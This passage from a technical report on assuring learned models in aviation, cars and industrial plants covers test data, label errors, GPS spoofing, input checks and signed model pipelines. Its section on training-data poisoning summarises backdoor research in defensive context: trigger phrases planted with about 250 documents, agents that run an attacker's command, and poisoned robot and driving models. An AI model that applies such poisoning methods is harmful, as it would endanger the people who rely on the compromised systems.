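But low sun or dirt on the sign could spoil all 12 images at once. In the worst case, the images all succeed or fail together, so taking 12 is no better than taking one. The network must then miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000, and showing that with the same confidence takes about 15,000 different sign encounters without a miss. That is nearly as many encounters as Iris Automation flew, and the developer could not use any of the 15,000 for training. Real systems fall between these extremes, and a developer who doesn't know how strongly the errors are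 linked cannot say how many test images are enough.

### Later approvals

In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that the agency's framework would make it possible to certify a first Level 1 AI system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). EASA's AI levels describe how work is divided between people and machines, and are separate from the assurance levels A to E. At Level 1, the AI assists a human. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of the year.

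It is unclear whether EASA has approved an airborne AI model. AVweb's September 2026 survey of the agency's AI work, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, covers draft regulations and a competition whose finalists include a decision aid for pilots, but mentions no approved airborne model. An approval could have gone unreported, especially for a minor function inside a larger product.

Any early European approval will probably be for level C or below, because EASA has said it will initially reject applications in which the learned component includes level A or B items. It will also accept only models trained on labelled examples before installation. The FAA's roadmap sets no equivalent limit, but the agency wants to start with low-criticality functions, such as level D advice to pilots, and expand as it gains confidence.

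The Collins agreement is therefore the clearest public precedent. It shows that the FAA will accept a learned model at level D when the applicant documents the data and test results. Its value for developers of camera systems is limited because it does not establish how much image data would be enough, or what the FAA would require if a wrong answer could do more harm than a poor choice of altitude.

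## How much harm can badly sourced training data do?

Training data can contain accidental faults, such as wrong labels, missing conditions or damaged files. It can also be corrupted deliberately to change how a model behaves, which is called data poisoning. In both cases, the proportion of bad data is a poor guide to the harm. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that large models tolerate a lot of random error, while a tiny amount of deliberate corruption can cause targeted mistakes.

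Errors in training data do more harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images of 20 mph signs (10%) have the wrong label. If the errors are random, each of the other 42 sign types gets two or three of these images, and the 900 correct labels easily outweigh them. But if all 100 are partly hidden signs labelled "30 mph", the model will probably learn to misread partly hidden signs.

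### Label errors in driving data

Researchers can measure label errors by relabelling a public dataset more carefully and comparing the results. KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes, has 7,481 labelled images. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had several people check each possible pedestrian in those images, and found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate (*From Label Error Detection to Correction*, 2025). They then relabelled seven types of object and found 63,348 objects, compared with 39,597 in the original labels (*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, 2026).

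Most of the additional objects are small, partly hidden or crowded together, and many are in areas that the original labellers marked as "don't care". If we count only clearly identifiable objects at least 40 pixels tall, the missing ones amount to 2.4% of the original labels, and badly placed boxes to another 5.5%. The full count, including small objects, matters more for a car that must notice distant traffic at motorway speed.

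The new labels had a large effect on test scores. The scores are for average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector finds objects and places boxes around them, with a penalty for false alarms. A detector trained on KITTI's original labels scored 74.7 against those labels but only 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a detector trained on much broader data, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because it had been losing points for finding real objects that the original labellers had left out. The KITTI detector had learned to leave them out too. These results show that a model can learn the omissions in its labels and score well on a test with the same omissions. They don't show which detector would be safer in a car, since some of the omissions were intentional.

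Errors can also come from the way a sensor works. A rotating lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves three metres in that time. Labellers often drew the box where the laser had hit the car, although the label was supposed to give the car's position at a slightly different moment. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place, with the largest errors on fast-moving objects. Correcting the boxes changed detectors' test scores by more than the usual gap between one leading method and the next.

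Several of these researchers work for the truck maker Traton, and they found the same error in their proprietary dataset as in two public ones. Even if the company had documented every sensor, date and labeller, the boxes could still have been in the wrong place.

Labelling instructions also leave gaps. In an interview study, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one practitioner said that nobody can write guidelines for unknown situations. Another described uncertainty over whether a person on a scooter counted as a relevant pedestrian. Some teams also had no systematic way to review errors, so the same ones recurred in later rounds of labelling.

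Software can find some label errors by comparing the labels with a detector's output. In 2025, Penquitt and colleagues found that even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors in pedestrian labels. They warned that careless relabelling can add more errors than it removes. In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues calculated that checking every disagreement between the labels and the detector on the KITTI dataset would find almost all the errors, but a reviewer would have to check about 56 disagreements for each real error. Checking only the disagreements where the detector was most confident made the work manageable, but found just 62% of the errors.

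### Damaged files and mislabelled plant records

The documented accidents involve data in conventional systems, but training data can fail in some of the same ways. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2021), a professional network, lists 32 accidents and incidents in which data may have played a part. In one, software planned the loading of the container ship *Annabella* using incorrect container specifications. Others involved engine calibration data on an Airbus A400M and lost data on the Cambrian Line railway. The club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) also mentions aircraft that tried to take off from the wrong runway and patients who received too much radiation.

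In one case on the list, someone imported test results during the Covid-19 pandemic into an Excel file that dropped everything after the first 65,536 records without warning. Suppose a car maker did the same with an index of 80,000 recordings, made at an even rate over a year and sorted by date. The file would lose everything after late October, including most of the dark evenings and all the December snow. Comparing the number of records before and after the import would reveal the loss.

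In industrial plants, a small labelling mistake can teach a model to accept the events it should detect. Some monitoring models learn only from records of normal operation and raise an alarm when new readings differ from those records. If someone notes the wrong start time for a cyberattack, the training data may include some records of the attack. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on 11 detectors, using data from a water treatment testbed.

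The researchers scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are real. A perfect score is 1. For the first three detectors, the table shows what happened when the researchers added randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the normal training data. For the fourth, it shows what happened in the worst condition tested.

| Detector | How it judges a new reading | F1 with clean data | F1 with bad data |
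|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | How well a neural network can reconstruct a sequence of readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Angle-based detector | The angles between the reading and nearby training records | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Principal component analysis | Fit to the main patterns in all the data | 0.81 | 0.77 (worst case) |

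A few bad records can do a lot of damage to the nearest-neighbour detector because it judges each new record by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Once the training data contains five records similar to an attack, new attacks of that kind look normal. Principal component analysis summarises all the records together, so a few bad ones change it much less. An engineer who chose a detector by its score on clean data would have picked one of the more vulnerable ones.

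Adding modest random noise to normal records had little effect on any detector. The experiment used only one testbed, and Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm thresholds with clean data, which a plant with faulty records might not have. The attack records would have done the same damage if an intruder had added them on purpose.

### How many poisoned examples does an attacker need?

Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger and behave normally otherwise. An attacker first has to get poisoned examples into the training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that this was cheap for large collections of web images. Many such datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change the image there after the list is published. Some addresses were on expired domains that anyone could buy. For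 $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They knew of no real attack of this kind.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison. Researchers at the time usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to supply more of it. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

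The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), giving the larger models more text. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained versions with half and twice as much clean text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

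The attack worked with 250 documents at every size, but not with 100. A poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data, a share about 20 times as large, and had a similar effect. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the team fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on a smaller dataset. This held even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A likely reason is that clean data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the model's response to the trigger.

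The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive further training. They poisoned only the initial training data of three models, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When an ordinary-looking trigger was present, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The figures for the two smaller agents were 51.9% and 13.1%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored about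 the same as clean models on ordinary tasks.

These attacks used far more poison than the earlier study, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the amount to about 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of trigger, and was only 10.5% for the largest agent when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

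The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples worked, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more. Model size also matters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the larger of two related models needed fewer poisoned examples.

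### Poisoned robots and driving models

Experiments on physical systems are newer and smaller. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a real robot arm to pick up a toy brick and place it on a square, using 320 recorded demonstrations. The arm succeeded about half the time. After they added three poisoned demonstrations, it still succeeded about half the time on normal instructions, but it failed all 90 trials in which the instruction contained a trigger word, moving to a fixed position instead.

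With one poisoned demonstration, the success rate with the trigger was 6.7%. Poisoning caused only part of that drop, since the unfamiliar word alone reduced the clean model's success rate to 27.8%. Bühler and Schutera tested only one task, one robot and one trigger word. They also don't know whether the number or the share of poisoned demonstrations matters for robots. A public collection of robot data contained about 22,900 demonstrations. If the share matters, an attacker would need to contribute about 230 (1%), but if the number matters, a handful might be enough. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that replacing five of 500 demonstrations created a backdoor in a simulated robot.

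*BadDreamer* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on a driving model that predicts how a traffic scene will develop. With up to 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the attack affected the planned driving in 86.2% of cases when a particular kind of road user appeared. Similar-looking road users also triggered it in about a quarter to a third of cases, so such a backdoor could cause harm even with no attacker present. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the trigger made a model give very long answers, which could delay a car's decisions.

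In all these driving experiments, the models performed about as well as before on normal inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one in a million normal images, a random test set of 10,000 images has only about a 1% chance of containing it.

### What would restricting sources prevent?

A developer that used only its own recordings would avoid the attack on web images and would not depend on strangers' robot demonstrations. Developers who need web data can check each download against a published hash. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets Carlini and colleagues examined adopted such checks. The checks also reject harmless changes, such as resizing, and they don't catch an image that was already bad when the maintainer recorded its hash.

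Restricting data sources would not have prevented the misplaced boxes in the Traton researchers' own data. It also would not keep attack records out of a plant's normal data, because those records come from the plant itself.

It also offers limited protection against an insider. Souly and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, although researchers have studied this risk less. One person could do a lot of damage quickly. In the 2025 KITTI work, drawing a box took about 44 seconds, so a labeller could draw 250 bad boxes in about three hours.

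A second person can check a random sample of the labels. If the sample covers a fraction *f* of the data and the checker recognises every bad example, the chance of finding at least one of *k* bad examples is approximately

$$P(\text{at least one found}) = 1-(1-f)^k$$

If an attacker planted 250 poisoned examples, checking 1% of the data would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one. With three examples, as in the robot experiment, the chance is only 3%, and the checker would have to examine 63% of the data to raise it to 95%. These figures are optimistic because a well-designed poisoned example may look normal.

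A developer who starts from an existing network, as Hawkins's team did, can also import a backdoor in its weights. Hu and colleagues' results show that later training on clean data may not remove it. Restrictions on data sources therefore need to cover the existing network's training data, which the developer may be unable to inspect.

### The price in rare conditions

Strict limits on sources also exclude useful data. Suppose a load falls off a lorry in front of a car about once in every million kilometres of driving, and a developer has recorded two million kilometres. It would expect to have two examples, but there is a 14% chance it has none. If four similar companies each share another two million kilometres, the chance of having none falls to about 1 in 22,000. But if each company's data has a 2% chance of containing a serious hidden fault, there is about an 8% chance that at least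 one of the four has supplied faulty data.

There is a good argument that varied data can be worth that risk. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that training on noisy web data can improve a model's performance on unfamiliar inputs. *Safety Critical Integrity Assurance in Large Datasets* (Hessami and Sutherland, 2020) argues that checking every item before use worked when safety-critical datasets were small but becomes increasingly useless at the scale AI needs. It calls for datasets detailed enough to capture rare events and suggests checking related datasets from different sources against each other.

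The lidar errors show how such a comparison could help. In Justo Miro and colleagues' examples, the box in one public dataset was ahead of the moving vehicle's true position, while the boxes in the other public dataset and the proprietary one were behind it. A developer with only one of these datasets might assume its boxes were correct, but one who compared the two public datasets would have a reason to investigate.

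Adding varied data is much less useful against backdoors, because clean examples do little to dilute a fixed number of poisoned ones. For a detector trained on recordings from a few known suppliers, conditions missing from the data are probably the greater danger. Backdoors matter more for a model that uses community data or public starting weights, since many strangers may have contributed and normal tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

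Developers can accept varied training data and still be strict about test data. If the training labels are wrong but the test labels are right, testing can reveal the damage. In the water treatment experiment, the researchers kept the test records clean, so they could measure how badly the detectors had failed.

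## How is the data a system takes in during operation restricted and checked?

Good training data does not protect a system from false inputs during operation, so engineers also limit the sources it accepts data from and check that data. Most of the evidence comes from conventional avionics and control systems, but a learned model that takes inputs from the same equipment has the same problems.

### Which inputs can a system authenticate?

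Authenticating an input means confirming that it came from the claimed source and that nobody changed it on the way. Only some inputs can be authenticated.

| Input | Can the system authenticate the source? | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Yes, if the sensor and the computer share a key, but many older data buses have no such protection | The sensor may be faulty, or something in front of it may mislead it |
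| Satellite positioning | Not with the ordinary civil GPS signal; Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their orbit data | An attacker can record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it late |
| Maps and navigation databases | Yes, if the supplier signs the file | The map may be out of date |
| Messages from other vehicles or aircraft | Yes for cars that sign their messages; no for the position broadcasts of aircraft (ADS-B) | A genuine sender may have its own position wrong |
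| Operator commands | Usually, through logins and keys | An authorised person can make a mistake or lose a password |
| Software and model updates | Yes, if the maker signs them | The signed version may contain a fault |

Some of the gaps are in equipment that crews use every day. According to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, weak authentication leaves text messages between pilots and air traffic controllers open to spoofing. An attacker could, for example, send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance. FLYING Magazine's *DHS Issues Warning On Cybersecurity In Light Aircraft* describes research showing that an attacker could also put false altitude, airspeed and engine readings onto a light aircraft's internal data bus.

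Where the two ends can share a secret key, message authentication works like this:

1. The sender adds a counter to the message, which goes up by one each time.
2. It uses the key to calculate a short tag from the message and the counter, and sends all three.
3. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key, and rejects the message if the tags differ.
4. It also rejects any message whose counter is not higher than the last one.

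An attacker who changes a speed from 80 to 30 needs a new tag, and without the key can only guess it. A guess at a 24-bit tag has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right. The counter stops the attacker from successfully resending a recorded genuine message. Cars that exchange messages with strangers cannot share a secret key with all of them, so they use digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can create.

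### Plausibility limits and cross-checks

An authentic message can still be wrong, so engineers also check whether its contents make sense. They can set a permitted range for a value, limit how fast it may change, or compare it with related quantities. In Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing*, a section of a pilot's manual, one sign of a false GPS signal is a ground speed that doesn't fit the aircraft's airspeed, heading and expected wind.

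An aircraft flying at 450 knots through the air, in winds of up to 100 knots, must have a ground speed between 350 and 550 knots, so a reading of 200 knots fails a check against that range. But a false signal that adds only 10 knots to the reading passes, and after an hour the calculated position is 10 nautical miles out.

Comparing the position with an independent sensor can catch a slow drift, but only if the drift is larger than that sensor's own error. An inertial system, for example, calculates position from the aircraft's accelerations and rotations. It needs no outside signal, but its errors build up. If it can drift by two nautical miles an hour, then after five hours the check has to tolerate a difference of 10 nautical miles to avoid false alarms. When two sensors disagree, the comparison also doesn't show which one is wrong. With a third, the system can use the two that agree,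 as long as the same fault cannot affect both.

Moran and Larkoski (2023), in *Resilience Evaluation for Timing Systems*, tested this approach on precise timing equipment that combined a GPS receiver, a receiver for Russia's GLONASS satellites and an isolated clock. A false signal made GPS time drift by about 25 nanoseconds every second, or 90 microseconds an hour. The equipment detected the drift in 3 seconds and stopped using GPS. Its typical error rose from 1.0 to 2.6 nanoseconds during the attack and was 1.2 afterwards. It began to recover 46 seconds after the false signal ended. The testers deliberately chose a detectable drift and left GLONASS undisturbed, so a slower drift or an attack on both satellite systems would be a harder test.

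### Detecting inputs outside the operational design domain

An input can be authentic and accurate and still come from conditions the model was not built for. To detect this, the system needs a boundary for its operational design domain that it can check inputs against while running. Separate limits on each parameter are not enough, because the allowed range of one parameter can depend on the value of another.

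Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, draw this boundary from recorded conditions. Each recorded point, such as one combination of altitude, speed and visibility, gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. At one standard width from the point the score is 0.61, and at three widths it is 0.01. The scores α_i from all the points combine into

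$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two recorded points give a new condition scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. The system treats the condition as inside the domain if the combined score reaches a threshold. Developers can also supply examples they know are outside the domain. If one of these examples scores too high, the method narrows the influence of the nearest recorded points until the example's score is low enough.

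The threshold determines how often the system raises a false alarm by wrongly excluding a valid condition. Developers choose the rate they will accept, then use the scores of a separate set of valid examples to set the threshold. For a rate of 1% and 999 examples, they would put it at the tenth-lowest score. A new valid condition then has a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the examples.

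With a 1% false-alarm rate, a system that checks ten times a second would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut this to about one every 28 hours if the checks were independent. The real improvement would be much smaller, because conditions barely change in a tenth of a second and so consecutive checks are not independent.

The budget does not limit misses. The method is certain to exclude the outside examples that developers supplied, but nobody can calculate a miss rate for conditions that nobody thought of. Testers can measure the miss rate for a particular kind of condition. If the system rejects all of about 300 new, independent examples of volcanic ash, they can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of such cases, but this result does not apply to other conditions, such as a dust storm.

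### How a false GPS position spreads through an airliner

Spoofing of airliners shows what happens when these checks are missing or depend on one another. A spoofer broadcasts imitation satellite signals, and a receiver that locks onto them calculates a false position or time. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024) dates the severe effects on civil aviation to September 2023. Spoofing affected about 300 flights a day by January 2024, and 41,000 flights in total between 15 July and 15 August that year.

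The receiver sends its position, speed and time to many other systems over the aircraft's data bus. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), which wrote the detailed technical analysis, identifies the lack of any way to isolate the receiver from them as a major problem. The false data can spread in several ways:

- **Navigation.** The flight management system looks for the most accurate source of position. A spoofed receiver can report high accuracy, so the system may choose it, and the aircraft can slowly leave its route.
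- **Radio beacons.** These could reveal the error, but the system looks up their locations in a database. If the false position is far away, it rejects the real beacons as too distant.
- **Inertial position.** Newer hybrid systems use GPS to correct their drift, so they can take in the false position. They also calculate a purely inertial position, which spoofing does not affect.
- **Ground warnings.** The enhanced warning system compares position and GPS altitude with a terrain database, and can order a crew to climb when there is no terrain ahead. Some weather radars get their GPS data from this system.
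- **Clock.** A false date or time can make the ground system reject text messages from the aircraft as too old or from the future.

Boeing (2026) adds false guidance on head-up displays and the loss of some automatic approach functions to the list. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that a Boeing 787 aborted two landings, one of them 50 feet above the ground, after a lost GPS signal caused a series of instrument problems.

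GPS receivers have a built-in consistency check that calculates the position repeatedly, leaving out one satellite each time. If leaving out satellite 7 makes all the others agree, satellite 7 is probably faulty. Engineers designed this check to catch a single faulty satellite. When every signal comes from the same spoofer, the signals agree with one another and the check passes.

### Why the receiver can stay corrupted

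Each satellite broadcasts data about its own orbit, which the receiver stores and uses until it expires. A spoofer usually broadcasts false orbit data too, and the receiver may keep it after the false signal has gone. The workgroup describes a worst case:

1. An aircraft is using satellites 1 to 10 when it enters a spoofed area. The spoofer imitates satellites 13 to 20 and sets the time a few hours ahead. The receiver stores false orbits for those eight satellites.
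2. The aircraft leaves the area and the receiver picks up the real satellites 1 to 10 again. It has good orbit data for them, so the position and time look right.
3. An hour or more later, some of the first satellites set and the real satellites 13 to 20 rise. They broadcast correct orbits, but the false data has a later expiry time, so the receiver keeps it.
4. The receiver combines real signals with false orbits. As more of the good satellites set, its position gets worse.

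A warm restart does not help, because it restarts the calculation without clearing the stored orbits. A cold restart clears them, but most receivers do not perform one automatically. Some operators have had to send the receiver back to the manufacturer for a full reset.

The workgroup presents this sequence as plausible but unconfirmed. Its main example is United flight 83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. After spoofing early in the flight, the aircraft's reported track jumped about for the rest of the journey. An inertial system would have drifted smoothly, so a receiver mixing good and bad orbit data is a better explanation. However, the evidence comes from the track, not the receiver's memory.

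Losing GPS altogether does less damage than spoofing. Crews can still navigate with inertial systems and radio beacons, and they know which functions they have lost. Boeing's *Recommended Best Practices in Case of GNSS Interference* (2025) includes planned changes to receivers, terrain warnings and sensor selection, which aim to make spoofing result only in a loss of service.

### What the Resilient PNT framework requires

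The US Department of Homeland Security published the current version of its Resilient PNT Conformance Framework in 2022. PNT stands for positioning, navigation and timing. The framework has four levels, and each includes the requirements of those below it. The following summary comes from CISA's *Federal Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Services Acquisitions Guidance* (2024), written by the US cybersecurity agency for federal buyers:

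- **Level 1:** The equipment checks that stored data from outside has the values and format that the relevant standards allow. Users can clear or reset all memory by hand, and can securely reload the built-in software.
- **Level 2:** The equipment identifies corrupted sources, keeps them out of its calculations and brings them back automatically when they recover.
- **Level 3:** Corrupted data from one source cannot corrupt another, and the equipment compares all its sources.
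- **Level 4:** The sources use different technologies, so that one kind of attack cannot affect them all.

The levels fit the airliner problems closely. Level 1 would let a crew or mechanic clear the false orbits, but the format check might miss them because a spoofer can send false values in a valid format. Clearing memory also removes good data, so the system has to rebuild its position estimate. A flight management system that rejects radio beacons because of a false GPS position would fail level 3.

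CISA expects critical infrastructure to need at least level 2. But its guidance is voluntary, and meeting a level does not certify equipment for use in aircraft. NIST's draft *Foundational PNT Profile* (2026), which gives further US guidance on using positioning, navigation and timing services responsibly, was open for comment until July 2026.

### Zones and one-way gateways in industrial plants

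A plant operator can control the path of data more tightly than an airline can, because most of the data travels over the operator's own network. Operators divide this network into zones and restrict traffic between them, an approach also found in the industrial security standard IEC 62443. A common model places sensors and valves at level 0, their controllers at level 1, process supervision at level 2, site-wide supervision at level 3, and office networks at levels 4 and 5.

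CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight other agencies from seven countries co-wrote, applies this model to AI. Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, for instance to warn of a failing pump. Large language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

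They also encourage operators to push data out to an AI system instead of giving it lasting access to the plant network. A one-way gateway can enforce this in hardware. It has a light source on the plant side and only a light detector on the other, so data cannot travel back. An attacker who takes over a maintenance model outside the gateway can make it give bad advice, but cannot use that connection to open a valve.

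The gateway blocks confirmations as well as attacks, so the plant side receives no confirmation that its data arrived. Updates to the plant's software need another way in. When advice comes back through people, the agencies want staff to be able to check it against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or what they can see and hear. They also advise operators to limit how much AI controls equipment without human involvement, and to keep conventional automation or manual control available.

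Stuxnet, the best-known attack on a plant, shows why such independent evidence matters. The malware, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It could spread on USB drives, so separating the plant from the internet did not keep it out. It recorded normal readings and replayed them to the monitoring systems while it changed how the centrifuges ran.

Checking that values were plausible would not have exposed the replay, because every replayed value had once been a real measurement. Authenticating messages from the sensors would not have been enough either, since the malware was in the controller that received them. Two displays fed by that controller would have agreed. A gauge with its own wiring could have shown the difference. A search for repeated sequences could also have exposed the replay, because real measurements contain small random variations that almost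 never recur exactly.

### Why field data needs quarantine

Developers want data collected in service because it contains rare conditions missing from their training sets. But that data also includes any false input that got past the checks. For example, a car maker might use its customers' cars to update a map of stop signs. If a spoofer shifted the cars' reported positions by 200 metres, genuine images of stop signs would be recorded at the wrong locations. A model trained on these records would learn the error and retain it after the spoofing stopped.

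Developers can prevent this by holding field data in a separate store until someone has checked it. They need to store each recording with the software version, the state of the sensors and any alarms from the journey. The airliner case suggests that they should hold everything recorded between the first sign of spoofing and the next cold restart, not just the minutes when an alarm was active, because a receiver can give false positions hours later.

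Boeing already collects some of the information this would need. *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that logs which symptoms of interference an aircraft experienced and where. Boeing uses the log to study interference, but a developer could use a similar one to decide which recordings to hold.

The detector for conditions outside the domain will flag unusual weather as well as false signals, and the unusual weather may be the most useful part of the data. Reviewers therefore have to separate the two before deleting anything, which takes time and will sometimes go wrong.

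A model that learns continuously in service can change as soon as each input arrives, which leaves no time for this review. Adelard acknowledges that such learning helps a system adapt to slowly changing conditions, but the lack of review gives regulators another reason to prefer frozen models. A false input can still make a frozen model give a wrong answer, but without changing the weights it uses for later inputs.

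A frozen model can lose accuracy in a plant where equipment ages or the process changes, because the readings move away from its training data. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to update and revalidate models regularly.

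## How is it shown that the installed software and model are the approved ones, and that they work?

Component verification has to show that the installed part is the approved one and that it works correctly. Cryptography gives good evidence that the part is the approved one, but it is much harder to show that it works correctly, especially for the model.

### Signatures and secure boot

A hash alone is not enough to detect a replaced model in a car, because an attacker who replaces the model can also replace the hash stored next to it. Makers therefore add a digital signature.

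The maker keeps a private key, and every car holds the matching public key. In RSA, a widely used method, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. To sign a file with the hash *h*, the maker calculates

$$s = h^{d} \bmod n$$

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The car calculates *s*^*e* mod *n* and compares the result with the hash of the file it received.

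With the toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a file with the hash 4 gets the signature 16, because 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The car cubes 16 to get 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the file's hash, so the signature is valid. If an attacker substitutes a file with the hash 5, the remainder no longer matches the hash. Anyone can work out *d* here, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys use an *n* with hundreds of digits, and their security depends on nobody being able to factor it. Cars and aircraft can stay in use for decades, so their computers need a way to change to a new signature method if someone breaks the old one.

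The check is useless if an attacker can remove the program that performs it. Secure boot deals with this by starting from a program that nobody can change:

1. When the computer powers up, it runs a small program built permanently into the chip. The chip also holds the public key, or a hash of it, in memory that nobody can rewrite.
2. This program checks the signature of the bootloader, the next program in line, and starts it only if the signature is valid.
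3. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks the application that runs the model, and the application checks the model.

The last check is easy to leave out because a model's weights are data rather than program code. If the chain covers only programs, an approved application can start up with an unapproved model.

Secure boot also checks files only when they load, so it would miss a bit flipped in memory later by radiation or a hardware fault. A weight of 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if one particular bit flips. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits, and the computer can also recalculate the hash of the weights while it runs to detect changes. At 500 megabytes per second, this takes a tenth of a second for a 50-megabyte model.

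### Bills of materials and signed models

A signature covers a finished product but does not show what is in it. To show the contents, makers use a bill of materials, which lists the product's software parts, models and datasets, with their versions and suppliers. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were first used to list software and now have fields for models and datasets too.

A software bill of materials is mainly useful after someone finds a flaw. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a newly found flaw in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. Certain inputs could make the library write past the end of its reserved memory. A car maker with a bill for every product can search for the affected versions in minutes, instead of having to ask each supplier, who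 may have to ask suppliers of their own.

For a learned model, a useful bill of materials lists the weights, any earlier model that training started from, the dataset versions, the training code and the conversion tool. A good provenance record already contains much of this. EASA asks developers to put the datasets and the tools that transformed them under configuration management, which means versioning them, controlling changes and archiving them. Makers also need this information to comply with bans on software from certain countries.

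A software bill of materials can be wrong. For example, if a supplier's programmer copied 200 lines from a library years ago, that library may not be listed. Tools that scan the finished program can find some of these omissions.

A model is usually several files, and its signature has to cover all of them. The sign detector's output might be a number, with a separate file listing the sign that each number stands for. An attacker who swapped two lines in that file could make the car read every 20 mph sign as 30 mph without changing the model's weights. Developers therefore write a manifest, which lists every file with its hash, and sign the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025. The computer has to check the signature before it opens the files, because some common model formats can contain code that runs as soon as the model loads.

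### From the training server to the car

In the earlier example, training run 18 produced a model file with the hash c403, and engineers converted it into a second file, 0f6b, for the car's smaller computer. Suppose the company signs a record at every step. The training server signs a record that run 18 produced c403. The conversion server checks that record, converts the file, and signs a record linking c403 to 0f6b. Testers then test 0f6b and sign the results.

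The release system confirms that all three records exist and agree. It then signs a manifest containing the hash 0f6b, the version number, and the type of car and computer the model is for. The release key stays inside a device that can sign with it but does not let anyone copy it. The car checks the manifest when it downloads the model and again whenever the car starts.

| Where | Substitution | What stops it |
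|---|---|---|
| Storage after training | Someone replaces c403 with a different model | The conversion server compares the file's hash with the signed training record |
| Conversion server | An attacker alters the converter so that it produces a modified model | A second server repeats the conversion and gets a different hash |
| Release system | An engineer submits a newer, untested file by mistake | The release system finds no test results for that hash |
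| Download | An attacker replaces the file on its way to the car | The file's hash does not match the signed manifest |
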